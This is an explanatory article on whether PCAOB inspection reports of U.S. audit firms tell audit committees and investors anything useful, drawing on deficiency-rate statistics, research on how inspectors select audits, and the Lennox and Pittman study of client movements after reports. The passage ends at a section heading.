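# Do PCAOB inspection reports inform audit clients and investors?

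## What an inspection report says and who is meant to use it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and placed it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, which appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Most of its staff work on inspections. They read the files of some of an audit firm's recent audits and write a report, part of which the PCAOB publishes. The PCAOB says it has published more than 4,000 of these reports. Since the early years of the program, accounting researchers have asked whether anyone outside the audit firms learns from them.

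### Why auditors have an inspector

A public company must by law hire an independent firm to audit its financial statements every year. The auditor tests a sample of the evidence behind the figures and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair under the accounting rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) explains that at larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, which is the set of checks the company uses to keep its figures right.

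Investors see the auditor's opinion but not the work behind it. They do not know how many invoices the auditor checked, or whether anyone questioned the managers about an optimistic forecast. Thorough and hasty audits normally end in much the same standard wording, and the difference may emerge only years later, when the company has to correct its accounts, if it emerges at all. The audit committee, the group of directors who by law appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, is closer to the work, but its members mostly see presentations rather than the audit files.

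For nearly 25 years the profession dealt with this through peer review, which Lennox and Pittman (2010) describe in *Auditing the auditors*. Every three years a firm that audited public companies had to be reviewed, usually by another audit firm, and it chose the reviewer itself. The reviewers read manuals and working papers, interviewed staff and gave an overall opinion. If they saw more than a remote possibility that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards, they mentioned the weakness but could still give a clean ("unmodified") opinion. They were supposed to give a modified opinion if they found evidence of an actual failure, and an adverse opinion in the worst cases. They seldom gave either, and firms that received one were more likely to change reviewers afterwards. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron,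 shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents.

After the collapse of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress moved the inspection of public-company audits from the profession to the PCAOB. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who may not be current employees of audit firms, and pays for them with fees on public companies in proportion to their market value. Some scholars objected to this change. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, whom Lennox and Pittman quote, argued that the earlier peer reviewers were practicing partners with up-to-date knowledge of industries and methods, and that the PCAOB had given up this expertise to appear independent.

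The peer review reports that preceded PCAOB inspections gave an overall verdict on the firm and disclosed weaknesses in its quality control, meaning its firm-wide arrangements for training, supervising and checking auditors. Published PCAOB reports give no overall verdict and normally don't criticize quality control. Despite its faults, peer review was informative enough that firms with clean verdicts tended to gain clients and firms with bad ones tended to lose them.

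### One inspection from start to finish

How often the PCAOB inspects a firm depends on how many issuers (companies with publicly traded securities) the firm audits. The U.S. Code requires an inspection every year for a firm that regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years for a firm with 100 or fewer. Sources differ on how many firms are inspected annually. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) lists six: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (the "Big Four"), plus BDO and Grant Thornton. Those six are the American members of the large global networks, and the PCAOB also inspects others annually. Its *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data* covers eight more, including RSM, Crowe and Moss Adams. The number changes as firms merge and as they win or lose clients; the Center for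 Audit Quality counted 11 annually inspected firms at the end of 2020. A client of one of these firms can expect a new report each year, while the latest report on a small firm may be three years old and cover audits older than that.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection: Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the report on Deloitte's latest inspection, shows how inspectors select audits. They chose 64, including 48 that they judged risky and 12 picked at random. The other four went to a "target team", which studies a few current topics, such as the use of offshore service centers for audit work. Deloitte had no say in the selection. The PCAOB warns that audits selected this way are not a representative sample of a firm's audits, and all three audits with serious findings came from the group judged risky.

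Inspectors spend from a few days to a few weeks on fieldwork for each audit. They review selected areas, usually the difficult ones (at Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits), by reading the work papers and interviewing the people who did the work. They do not redo the audit. They may also interview the chair of the client's audit committee about its dealings with the auditor, but otherwise they do not talk to the company, and they have no direct access to its books. They can therefore judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but often not whether the company's figures were right.

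When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they first discuss it with the firm and look at any further documents. If that does not settle the matter, they send a written statement of the problem, called a "comment form", and the firm may answer in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the problem in the report. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the firm receives a draft and has 30 days to challenge it before the Board, which can change the text. The Board approves the final version by majority vote. The firm then has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review findings it still disputes. The SEC may refuse, and if it accepts, it applies a standard of review that favors the PCAOB. The PCAOB does not publish the disputed findings until the review is over.

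Nearly all of this exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings a firm persuaded the PCAOB to drop between the comment form and the final report. This is one reason CLS Blue Sky Blog questioned the unusually good results the Big Four received in August 2026.

An inspection report also comes out long after the audits it covers. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected Deloitte audits that were mostly for fiscal years ending in 2024. The report is dated May 21, 2026, and the PCAOB (2026) posted it on August 13. By then a client company would normally have filed another full year of audited accounts.

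### The parts of a report

Part I.A holds the findings that matter most to outsiders. Each means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. Newspapers and most researchers use the firm's deficiency rate, which is the share of inspected audits with at least one such finding. For Deloitte it was three in 64, or just under 5 percent.

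The PCAOB sorts these audits into three classes. In the most serious class, the inspection led to the discovery that the audit opinion was wrong, and either the company had to restate its accounts or the auditor had to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control. Deloitte had no audits in this class. The second class is for audits with several deficiencies, and the third is for audits with only one.

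The first Deloitte entry, for "Issuer A – Consumer Staples", shows how technical the contents are. For certain business units, Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices at which the company recorded its sales. An auditor who has tested such controls and found them sound may check fewer individual sales. Deloitte had chosen its sample size for one unit as if it could rely on the controls, but it had no basis for doing so without tests, so the sample was too small. The finding does not show that Issuer A's revenue was misstated. Deloitte may also have done the missing work before the report came out, since the PCAOB includes a finding whether or not the auditor has since fixed the problem.

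Part I.B lists breaches of PCAOB rules that do not concern whether the auditor had enough support for its opinion. For example, in three of 61 audits, Deloitte failed to tell the audit committee certain things about the client's dealings with related parties. Before the PCAOB added this part in June 2020, it kept such breaches out of the public reports.

Part I.C covers independence, the requirement that an auditor have no stake in the client and do no work for it that would compromise the audit. The inspectors found ten cases, at eight issuers, in which the audit committee had not approved services in advance. Deloitte itself reported 110 possible breaches over 12 months at 67 issuers, about 3 percent of its issuer audits. Thirty-four were investments in audit clients, and in 21 of those the investor was on a team auditing a client. The number of reported breaches is hard to interpret because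 a firm that monitors its staff closely will find more than one that does not look, and the PCAOB cautions against using it to compare firms.

Part II contains any criticism of the firm's quality control. To write it, inspectors consider how the firm evaluates and pays its partners, chooses clients, and monitors its own audits. They also consider whether the deficiencies in individual audits suggest a common cause. In the public version of the Deloitte report, Part II has only a few general paragraphs explaining what a Part II is, so readers can't tell whether the PCAOB had any criticism.

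An appendix contains the firm's reply to the draft, though this too can be incomplete. The PCAOB leaves out comments on the nonpublic part unless the firm wants them published, and it routinely grants confidentiality to comments on points it dropped or corrected.

### What the public does not see, and why

Two omissions matter most for the usefulness of the reports, and they have different origins.

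The U.S. Code bars the PCAOB from publishing criticism of a firm's quality control if the firm addresses it to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems quickly, but it also keeps clients and investors from learning about problems the inspectors found. If the firm does not satisfy the Board in time, the PCAOB releases the withheld text in an expanded version of the original report, as it did with two reports on September 1, 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). Readers then see criticism that is at least a year old and also learn that the firm failed to address it to the Board's satisfaction, so studies of these releases have to account for both.

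PCAOB inspection reports identify audit clients by letter rather than by name. In a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, then Board member J. Robert Brown said that the first Board had chosen this practice, apparently after some disagreement, and that a later Board could change it. Brown wanted the Board to reconsider. The harm to the company from disclosure seemed negligible to him, because a deficiency in an audit is not a finding against the client, and he argued that a firm would try harder to avoid failures if it knew they would appear next to a client's name. A more modest step would be to list every company whose audit the PCAOB had inspected, without linking names to findings. The Board still uses letters, and it omits the client's industry where that could identify the company.

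Both omissions are likely to matter at least as much in the coming years. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to focus on firms' systems of quality control and to review individual audits mainly to confirm how those systems work. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, a speech of June 2026, he argued that audit failures are usually symptoms of a bad system, which seems right. But the statute requires the PCAOB to withhold criticism of those systems. Logothetis promised that the change would not push findings into the less visible parts of the reports, though it is not yet clear how the PCAOB will manage that under current law.

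### Three questions about usefulness

According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspections are meant to "assess, drive improvement in, and communicate audit quality". A firm that expects to be inspected may do better audits even if nobody outside it reads the report, so evidence that audits improved under the PCAOB does not show that the reports inform anyone. The reports can communicate audit quality only if people read them. The obvious readers are audit committees, which choose the auditor, and investors, who might use a report to decide what to buy or how to vote.

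Yet the PCAOB warns in its *2026 Inspection Procedures* that a report is not meant as a balanced report card or a rating tool. It prints three years of figures side by side but advises against comparing them without reading the underlying findings. Readers have to judge for themselves what a list of deficiencies means about a firm.

Whether the reports are useful depends on whether their intended readers see them, learn something new about audit quality from them, and act on what they learn. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

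Anyone can download an inspection report, but the audit committee of the company labeled Issuer A may not know that the label refers to its company. The committee can ask the auditor, but as Brown noted, the auditor does not have to answer. According to FM magazine's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* (2012), some committees had told the PCAOB that their auditors declined to discuss inspection results at all.

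A report can also add nothing to what its readers already know. An audit committee may have heard about a finding a year before publication if its auditor was candid. Investors may already think poorly of a firm whose clients keep restating their accounts. Or the findings may depend so much on which audits the inspectors happened to pick that readers learn little about the firm's other audits.

Much of the research starts with action because it is the easiest of the three to observe. Lennox and Pittman reasoned that if clients found the reports informative, firms with good reports would gain clients and firms with bad ones would lose them. Such shifts are fair evidence that clients took the reports seriously. Their absence is much weaker evidence that clients didn't, because changing auditors is expensive when the new firm has to learn the business, and a large company has few firms to choose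 from.

Suppose a bad audit would cost a company $10 million, and its audit committee puts the chance of one at 4 percent with its present auditor and 3 percent with a rival. Switching would reduce the expected loss by one percentage point of $10 million, or $100,000. If a critical inspection report then raises the committee's estimate for its present auditor to 6 percent, switching would reduce the expected loss by $300,000. But if the switch itself costs $500,000, the committee will still keep its auditor. A researcher who only counts auditor changes would miss that the report had informed the committee.

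The committee might also respond in ways that such a count misses. It can ask for a different partner, pay for more testing in the area the inspectors criticized, or question the auditor harder at the next meeting. In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), chairs told the PCAOB's staff that they regularly consider inspection results when they assess the auditor, but that the results do not necessarily decide the matter. Some clients may also want a lenient auditor. If a bad report drives careful companies away and attracts careless ones, the firm's number of clients can stay level even though both groups acted on the report.

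## What the published findings can show about an audit firm

Inspection reports can inform clients and investors only if good audit firms get better findings than bad ones. In the early reports, the number of weaknesses listed depended heavily on how many audits were inspected. Newer reports avoid that problem, but they are still based on a small, deliberately unrepresentative selection of each firm's work.

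### Why large firms had the longest lists of weaknesses

Lennox and Pittman counted the weaknesses in 545 reports that the PCAOB issued from 2005 to 2007. Almost half the reports listed none. The 11 reports with ten or more weaknesses were all on firms with at least 100 clients, and the average number of weaknesses rose steadily with firm size.

| Clients of the firm | Reports | Audits sampled (average) | Weaknesses per report | Weaknesses per sampled audit | Weaknesses per client |
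|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2–3 | 127 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4–10 | 137 | 3.4 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 11–99 | 102 | 5.9 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 100 or more | 22 | not disclosed | 10.50 | not available | 0.02 |

(Lennox and Pittman print the last two figures for the middle three groups in each other's columns. This must be a slip, because a firm cannot have more audits inspected than it has clients.)

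Inspectors reported by far the most weaknesses at the largest firms, mostly because they examined more of those firms' audits. A good deal of earlier research had found that large firms did better audits than small ones. At a firm with one client, inspectors could examine only one audit, while at firms with 11 to 99 clients they examined about six. Their fieldwork lasted a median of four days at firms with fewer than 100 clients and five months at firms with 100 or more. The reports listed each serious weakness in each audit, so examining more audits gave inspectors more chances to add to the count. Among firms with fewer than 100 clients, the number of clients made no significant difference to the count once Lennox and Pittman allowed for the number of audits sampled.

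Dividing the number of weaknesses by the number of audits sampled only partly solves this problem. At that time the PCAOB did not disclose the sample size for firms with 100 or more clients, so nobody could calculate the ratio for the firms that audited most of the stock market. Among the other firms, the ratio was 0.48 for those with one client and about 0.3 for the rest. One-client firms may have done worse audits, or inspectors may have examined a firm's only audit more thoroughly than any single audit at a bigger firm. The ratio cannot show which explanation is right.

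Dividing by the number of clients is worse, because it counts uninspected audits as if they were clean. For example, two firms might be equally bad, with one weakness in every third audit. The first has three clients, and the inspectors look at all three audits and find one weakness, or 0.33 per client. The second has 27 clients, and the inspectors look at six audits and find two weaknesses, or 0.07 per client, so it appears more than four times as good as the first.

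The counts contained some information about quality. Lennox and Pittman adjusted for firm size and found that PCAOB inspectors reported more weaknesses at firms that had earlier received a bad peer review. Two groups of reviewers working under different rules therefore agreed to some extent about which firms were weak. But readers had to adjust for size without help from the reports, and Lennox and Pittman found no sign that clients chose their auditors based on the counts.

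### What 64 audits can show

Reports on the largest firms now give the number of audits reviewed, so anyone can calculate a deficiency rate. The rate corrects for the basic effect of firm size on the number of deficient audits, but it counts an audit with one Part I.A deficiency the same as an audit with six.

In the reports the PCAOB published in August 2026, the Big Four had their lowest rates of Part I.A findings in years. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) lists the figures for the six largest firms. Each entry below is the number of audits with a Part I.A finding out of the number reviewed.

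| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
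| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The combined rate for the Big Four was 26 percent in both the 2022 and 2023 inspections, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

The samples are too small for an audit committee to conclude from the last column that EY is a better auditor than KPMG. Three of the 64 inspected EY audits were deficient, compared with eight of the 64 for KPMG. If the firms were equally good and the 11 deficient audits had fallen between them at random, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). Given KPMG's eight, EY would have needed one deficient audit or none for the difference to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Each firm's rate is also very uncertain. If the inspectors had picked the audits at random, EY's result would be compatible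 with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 13 percent, and KPMG's with a rate from 6 to 23 percent.

Chance is a poor explanation for EY's own improvement, from 18 deficient audits to three in samples of 64. The same test gives a probability of about one in 1,800 for a difference that large. CLS Blue Sky Blog, using a different method, put the odds at one in 6,000 for EY and one in 14,000 for the fall across the whole Big Four. The gap between the Big Four and the next two firms in 2025 is also too wide to be explained by chance, since BDO and Grant Thornton together had 19 deficient audits out of 56, and the Big Four had 20 out of 256.

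All these calculations are only a guide, because they treat the inspected audits as random draws. The inspectors judged three quarters of those at EY and KPMG to be risky. If the inspectors picked harder clients at one firm than at the other, the rates would differ even between equally good firms, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would not remove the difference. BDO and Grant Thornton also have different clients from the Big Four, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

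An article from NACD, an association of corporate directors, points out that risk-based selection also makes a firm look worse than it is across all its audits. Two of the new reports, PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), show the size of this bias because they state how many of the deficient audits had been selected for risk. Over three years at these two firms, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 70 of the 278 audits they had picked for risk (25 percent) and in nine of the other 95 (9 percent), which they had picked at random or for a special topic.

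The randomly selected audits alone would give a fairer estimate of a firm's work as a whole, but there are only 12 a year at each of these firms. In 2025, none of the 12 at EY, Deloitte or KPMG had a Part I.A finding, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent at each firm. Zero findings in 36 audits suggests a rate below about 8 percent for the three firms together, but this doesn't help anyone choose between them.

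### How inspectors choose the audits

The PCAOB is careful not to reveal how it identifies risky audits, since auditors could use the information to prepare. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, published in *Management Science*, Daniel Aobdia, Edward Xuejun Li, K. Ramesh and Min Shen studied this process using the SEC's logs of which internet addresses open which company filings in EDGAR, its online database. They identified the PCAOB's addresses and recorded whose filings its staff read between 2007 and 2016, which gave them 46,101 company-year observations.

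*Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (George Mason University, 2025) describes two checks on whether PCAOB staff's searches for a company's filings indicate that its audit is being inspected. For the small audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, searches were 61 to 132 percent higher in inspection years than in other years. The second check used transcripts from the criminal trial of David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner who had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The transcripts named 40 KPMG clients on those lists, and PCAOB staff had searched heavily for them.

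The searches followed public events. PCAOB staff looked more often at companies that had changed auditors, restated their accounts, gone bankrupt or received critical letters from the SEC. They also looked more often when a chief financial officer left, but generally not when a chief executive did. Very large companies could expect an inspection almost every year.

Aobdia, Li and colleagues used such public facts to build a model that estimates the chance of an inspection for each Big Four client. In *Internet Appendix (IA) For "Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process"*, the model scores 0.961 for KPMG's clients in 2016, which means that, given one client on the inspection list and one not on it, the model assigns the higher probability to the listed client about 96 percent of the time. The score probably overstates how well the model predicts inspections, because it measures the model's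 fit to the same KPMG data that the researchers used to build it. The PCAOB also picks some audits at random, which no model can predict.

The model predicts which audits the PCAOB will inspect, not which audits are bad. Companies that the model classified as inspected were no more likely than others to restate their accounts later. The amount of PCAOB searching predicted restatements, but only modestly. Aobdia and colleagues concluded that the PCAOB relies too much on conspicuous events that already point to a poor audit. They suggested that it may do so to avoid political trouble, but did not test that motive. If they are right about the pattern, a deficiency rate partly reflects how a firm handled clients whose troubles were already public, and may do little to predict where the next failure will be.

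### The dispute over the 2025 results

In October 2026 Logothetis said that PCAOB staff were still working to identify why the rates had fallen so much (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The firms may have done better audits, the inspectors may have picked easier audits or changed their methods, or the regulator may have become more lenient. More than one of these explanations may be true.

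The firms prefer the first explanation. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. A year earlier, when the rates had begun to fall, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) mentioned that teams at the larger firms were spending more of the week working together on site, junior staff were getting more training, and seniors were reviewing more of the work. Many of these changes dated from 2023, so their effects could well have kept growing. But neither EY nor the PCAOB's staff compared firms that made such changes with firms that did not.

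Firms without $1 billion to spend also improved. Jha reports that the rate fell from 52 to 18 percent at the other American firms with annual inspections, and from 53 to 32 percent at smaller American firms outside the global networks. Among the foreign members of the big networks, it rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent. That rate would probably have fallen too if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. The comparison is loose, however, because the PCAOB inspects most foreign and small firms only every third year, so each year's figures cover a different set of firms.

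A change in which audits the inspectors selected is a weaker explanation for the drop in deficiencies, at least for the changes that outsiders can check. In both 2024 and 2025, the inspectors chose 48 audits for risk, 12 at random and four for special topics at each of EY and KPMG. Among the 48 EY audits chosen for risk, the number with deficiencies fell from 17 to three. The inspectors also did not move to easier parts of the accounts. They reviewed EY's work on revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found deficiencies in nine, and in 2025 they reviewed it in 42 audits and found deficiencies in one. They may still have picked less troubled clients within the risky group, or demanded more proof before they wrote up a problem, and the published figures would not show either.

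George Kramer, who wrote the post on CLS Blue Sky Blog and spent 12 years as a lawyer in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, argues that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had by then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Kramer calculated that the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been 17 percent in 2025 if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 percent using the trend since 2023, and he found a drop to 8 percent implausible. His argument depends heavily on the starting year. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) puts the 2020 rate at 12 percent for the Big Four and 4 percent for Deloitte. A rate of 8 percent is low, but it is less surprising when compared with those figures than with the higher rates of the years that followed.

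Kramer's other main clue is the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four Big Four reports had carried the same date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, the one on PricewaterhouseCoopers June 12 and the one on EY July 22. Kramer suspected that some of the firms had challenged findings. In 1,192 reports on smaller firms inspected every three years, Aobdia and colleagues found that reports took longer to appear when more of the inspected audits were deficient. EY's report had only three deficient audits, so on that pattern it should have been among the quickest. That it came last gives Kramer's suspicion a little support.

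The public cannot see when a firm challenges findings before the Board, but it can usually see a challenge before the SEC. While the SEC considers a dispute, the PCAOB publishes the report with the disputed findings blacked out, unless the SEC orders otherwise. The PCAOB had done this with an earlier report on KPMG, but it published no such version of any Big Four report in 2026. Kramer therefore thought it more likely that the Board itself had removed findings. Firms do challenge findings before the SEC, though. In a notice listing eight reports dated April 30, the PCAOB (2026) also announced that it had updated an older report because of an SEC determination.

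Any suggestion that a Big Four firm challenged its 2025 findings, or that the Board or the SEC gave in, is conjecture. Kramer admitted that the argument rested on layers of speculation, but thought it even more speculative to assume that the whole fall came from four firms suddenly improving at once. Kramer also noted that Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant had both worked at EY, and asked for confirmation that they had stayed out of any challenge by the firm. The post offers no evidence that either took part in one.

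The timing counts against the idea that the new Board produced most of the fall. In September 2025, while inspections were still under way, acting chair George Botic said the PCAOB was certain that the six largest firms' deficiency rates would fall again. A week later, EY predicted a rate below 10 percent, or at most six of its 64 inspected audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). Logothetis and two other new members did not take office until February 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). So if EY based its forecast on what inspectors had told it by then, most of the drop from 18 deficient audits to three happened before the new members could remove any findings. However, EY may have already left out findings it expected to overturn.

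An earlier shift toward leniency is harder to rule out. Cornerstone Research counts 28 completed disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before the previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five after. Enforcement is separate from inspection, so this is indirect evidence, but inspectors who saw their agency under attack may have raised fewer doubtful points. But deficiency rates had already fallen in 2024 under Williams, whom few people considered lenient. Better audits probably account for a good part of the improvement, though the public record does not show how much.

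Audit committees can find out more than the public can. The law does not prohibit an audit firm from showing its clients the draft report or the inspectors' written comments, and Kramer urged audit committees of Big Four clients to ask which findings in the draft were missing from the final version.

### Deficient audits and wrong accounts

The audit profession has long argued that people read too much into deficiency rates. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry association, repeats the PCAOB's warning that the reports are not a ranking of firms. The arithmetic above supports that warning for the order within the Big Four. The warning is a weaker reason to ignore a gap as wide as the one between the Big Four and BDO, or a change as large as EY's.

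The Center for Audit Quality also argues that a deficient audit seldom means the accounts were wrong. Of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025, 39 had a Part I.A finding and only one led to a restatement, meaning that the company had to correct accounts it had already published. That is about one in 40 of the deficient audits.

The figure helps an investor judge whether a company's reported profits are real, but it is much less useful for judging the auditor. The PCAOB's heading for Part I.A is "Audits with Unsupported Opinions", and an auditor who signs an opinion without enough evidence has failed at the job even if the accounts turn out to be right, because the credit for the correct figures belongs to the company's own accountants.

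Restatements would also be rare if most companies kept decent books, whatever their auditors did. Suppose 2 percent of companies prepare accounts with a serious error that only a proper audit would catch. Then 39 companies with deficient audits would have, on average, fewer than one such error (39 × 0.02 = 0.78), even if those audits caught nothing. One restatement is therefore consistent both with deficiencies that hardly mattered and with useless audits.

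Some errors may also stay hidden, because the inspectors cannot check the company's own books. After a finding, the auditor may go back and do the missing work. If it then finds no error, that is evidence that the accounts were sound. But the reports do not show for each finding whether the auditor did the missing work.

A count of restatements also leaves out lesser corrections. After the 2024 inspection of EY, one client restated its accounts, and EY revised its opinions on internal control at that client and one other. In both the 2023 and the 2024 inspections of KPMG, a client corrected an error by adjusting the earlier figures in a later filing. The count would include only the EY client that restated its accounts.

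Serious errors turned up more often in the early reports. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Dana Hermanson and colleagues of 316 reports on small audit firms, issued up to June 2006. Of these, 22 (7 percent) disclosed that the inspection had led a client to restate. Lennox and Pittman also cite Katherine Gunny and Tracey Zhang, who found lower earnings quality where the PCAOB had identified departures from accounting rules in a client's accounts. Such a finding is more useful to an investor than a long list of tests the auditor did not perform.

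## Whether audit firms gain or lose clients after a report

Lennox and Pittman counted the clients that audit firms won and lost in the year after each PCAOB report, and found no reliable link between those changes and the weaknesses in the report. This is the main evidence that the reports tell clients little, and accounting researchers cited it for years. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, for example, cites it together with a 2015 study by Johnson, Keune and Winchel as a sign that bad reports seldom make American clients change auditors. But Lennox and Pittman's figures are also compatible with a modest reaction from clients.

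### How the test worked

In this test, Lennox and Pittman assume that most clients want a good auditor and would avoid one that a report showed to be weak. To support this, they cite earlier research in which companies with reputable auditors raised money more cheaply and audit firms with damaged reputations lost business.

For each of their 545 PCAOB reports, Lennox and Pittman used two databases of auditor changes to count the clients the audit firm gained and lost over the next 12 months. They chose 12 months because companies normally choose an auditor once a year. With a much shorter window, many clients would not have had a chance to act on the report.

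The analysis covers only cases in which a client dismissed its auditor, not those in which the auditor resigned. Careful firms tend to resign from risky clients, and weaker firms then take those clients on. Counting resignations could therefore make good firms appear to lose business and bad firms appear to gain it, which might hide a real reaction to the reports. Including resignations did not change the main results.

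The raw counts were awkward to use. The average firm gained 2.3 clients and lost 2.7, but one firm lost 145, and a few such giants would have dominated any average. Lennox and Pittman therefore gave each firm a score based on natural logarithms:

score = ln(1 + clients gained) − ln(1 + clients lost)

The score is zero if gains equal losses, positive if the firm gained more clients than it lost, and negative if it lost more. The formula adds one to each count because zero has no logarithm and most firms gained nobody or lost nobody. A firm that gained three clients and lost one scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. A firm that gained 70 and lost 60 scores only 0.15, because a net gain of ten clients matters less to a firm of that size. Lennox and Pittman also used a cruder measure, which records only whether each firm's number of clients rose, stayed level or fell.

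### What happened after PCAOB reports

The table gives the results for PCAOB reports and, for comparison, those Lennox and Pittman obtained by the same method for 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007.

| Report on the audit firm | Reports | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, no weaknesses | 248 | 21% | 11% | 0.091 |
| PCAOB, one weakness | 148 | 20% | 12% | 0.054 |
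| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32% | 34% | −0.022 |
| Peer review, clean | 1,018 | 17% | 8% | 0.085 |
| Peer review, unmodified but with weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% | 0.039 |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | 64 | 6% | 27% | −0.176 |

The average scores after PCAOB reports fall in the order one would expect if clients were paying attention. But scores varied so much from firm to firm that the differences could be chance. The largest, 0.113 between firms with no weaknesses and firms with several, has a t-statistic of 1.73. (A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they call a result significant.)

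Firms with several weaknesses often lost clients, but they also gained clients more often than other firms did. This is probably because large firms had the longest lists of weaknesses, and a firm with hundreds of clients rarely ends a year with the same number it started with, while a firm with one or two often does.

Lennox and Pittman ran regressions to allow for size and estimate the report's effect among otherwise similar firms. They controlled for each firm's number of clients, any pending lawsuit, its last peer review, and its client gains and losses in the year before the report. Those earlier gains and losses mattered a great deal, because firms that had been growing tended to keep growing.

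The study measured the content of the report in three ways because a plain count of weaknesses is biased against large firms. The coefficient (the estimated effect on the score) was −0.054 (t = −1.05) for the logarithm of one plus the number of weaknesses, −0.030 (t = −0.56) for weaknesses per inspected audit, and −0.084 (t = −1.54) for weaknesses beyond what would be expected of a firm of that size and record. The cruder up, level or down measure gave three more estimates, none of them significant. All six estimates are negative, as they would be if clients did react, but they are based on the same reports, so their agreement is only weak evidence of a reaction.

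### Other reasons for a missing reaction

Lennox and Pittman then tested other explanations, including that clients react only to serious findings. They sorted the reports by whether the auditor had missed an accounting error or given a wrong opinion, skipped a test, done an inadequate test, failed to "perform and document" the work, or failed in a way the inspectors called pervasive. None of these categories predicted client losses. Clients also did not react differently when the inspection had led to a restatement or revealed a breach of accounting rules. Later studies of serious findings, however, reached a different conclusion.

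Clients might also have believed the audit firm when it disagreed with the inspectors. Firms did so publicly in 86 cases, but excluding those reports barely changed the results.

Clients may also have heard about the findings from their auditor and left before the report was published, since about eight months typically passed between the end of an inspection and the report. Lennox and Pittman counted the gains and losses again around the date when the inspectors finished their work, and still found nothing significant.

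Some clients may have known which firms were weak before the PCAOB inspected them. The PCAOB seems to have used old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12 percent of those it inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. If the clients of these firms had read the same peer reviews, they would have learned little from the first PCAOB reports. But there was no significant reaction to the later inspections either, when few or none of the firms had received such opinions.

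To account for companies that might prefer a lenient auditor, Lennox and Pittman also removed 484 dismissals in which the company's filing mentioned trouble such as illegal acts, a restatement or a dispute with the auditor over accounting. They looked separately at audit firms with at least 100 clients, whose reports newspapers covered, and at smaller firms. None of these tests changed the result.

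These checks are thorough, but they all use the same 545 reports, and some use only a fraction of them. Only 22 reports were on firms with at least 100 clients, too few to detect anything but a very large loss of clients. The checks make it less likely that one particular complication hid a strong reaction, but they are much less helpful for telling a weak reaction from none.

### Clients did respond to peer reviews

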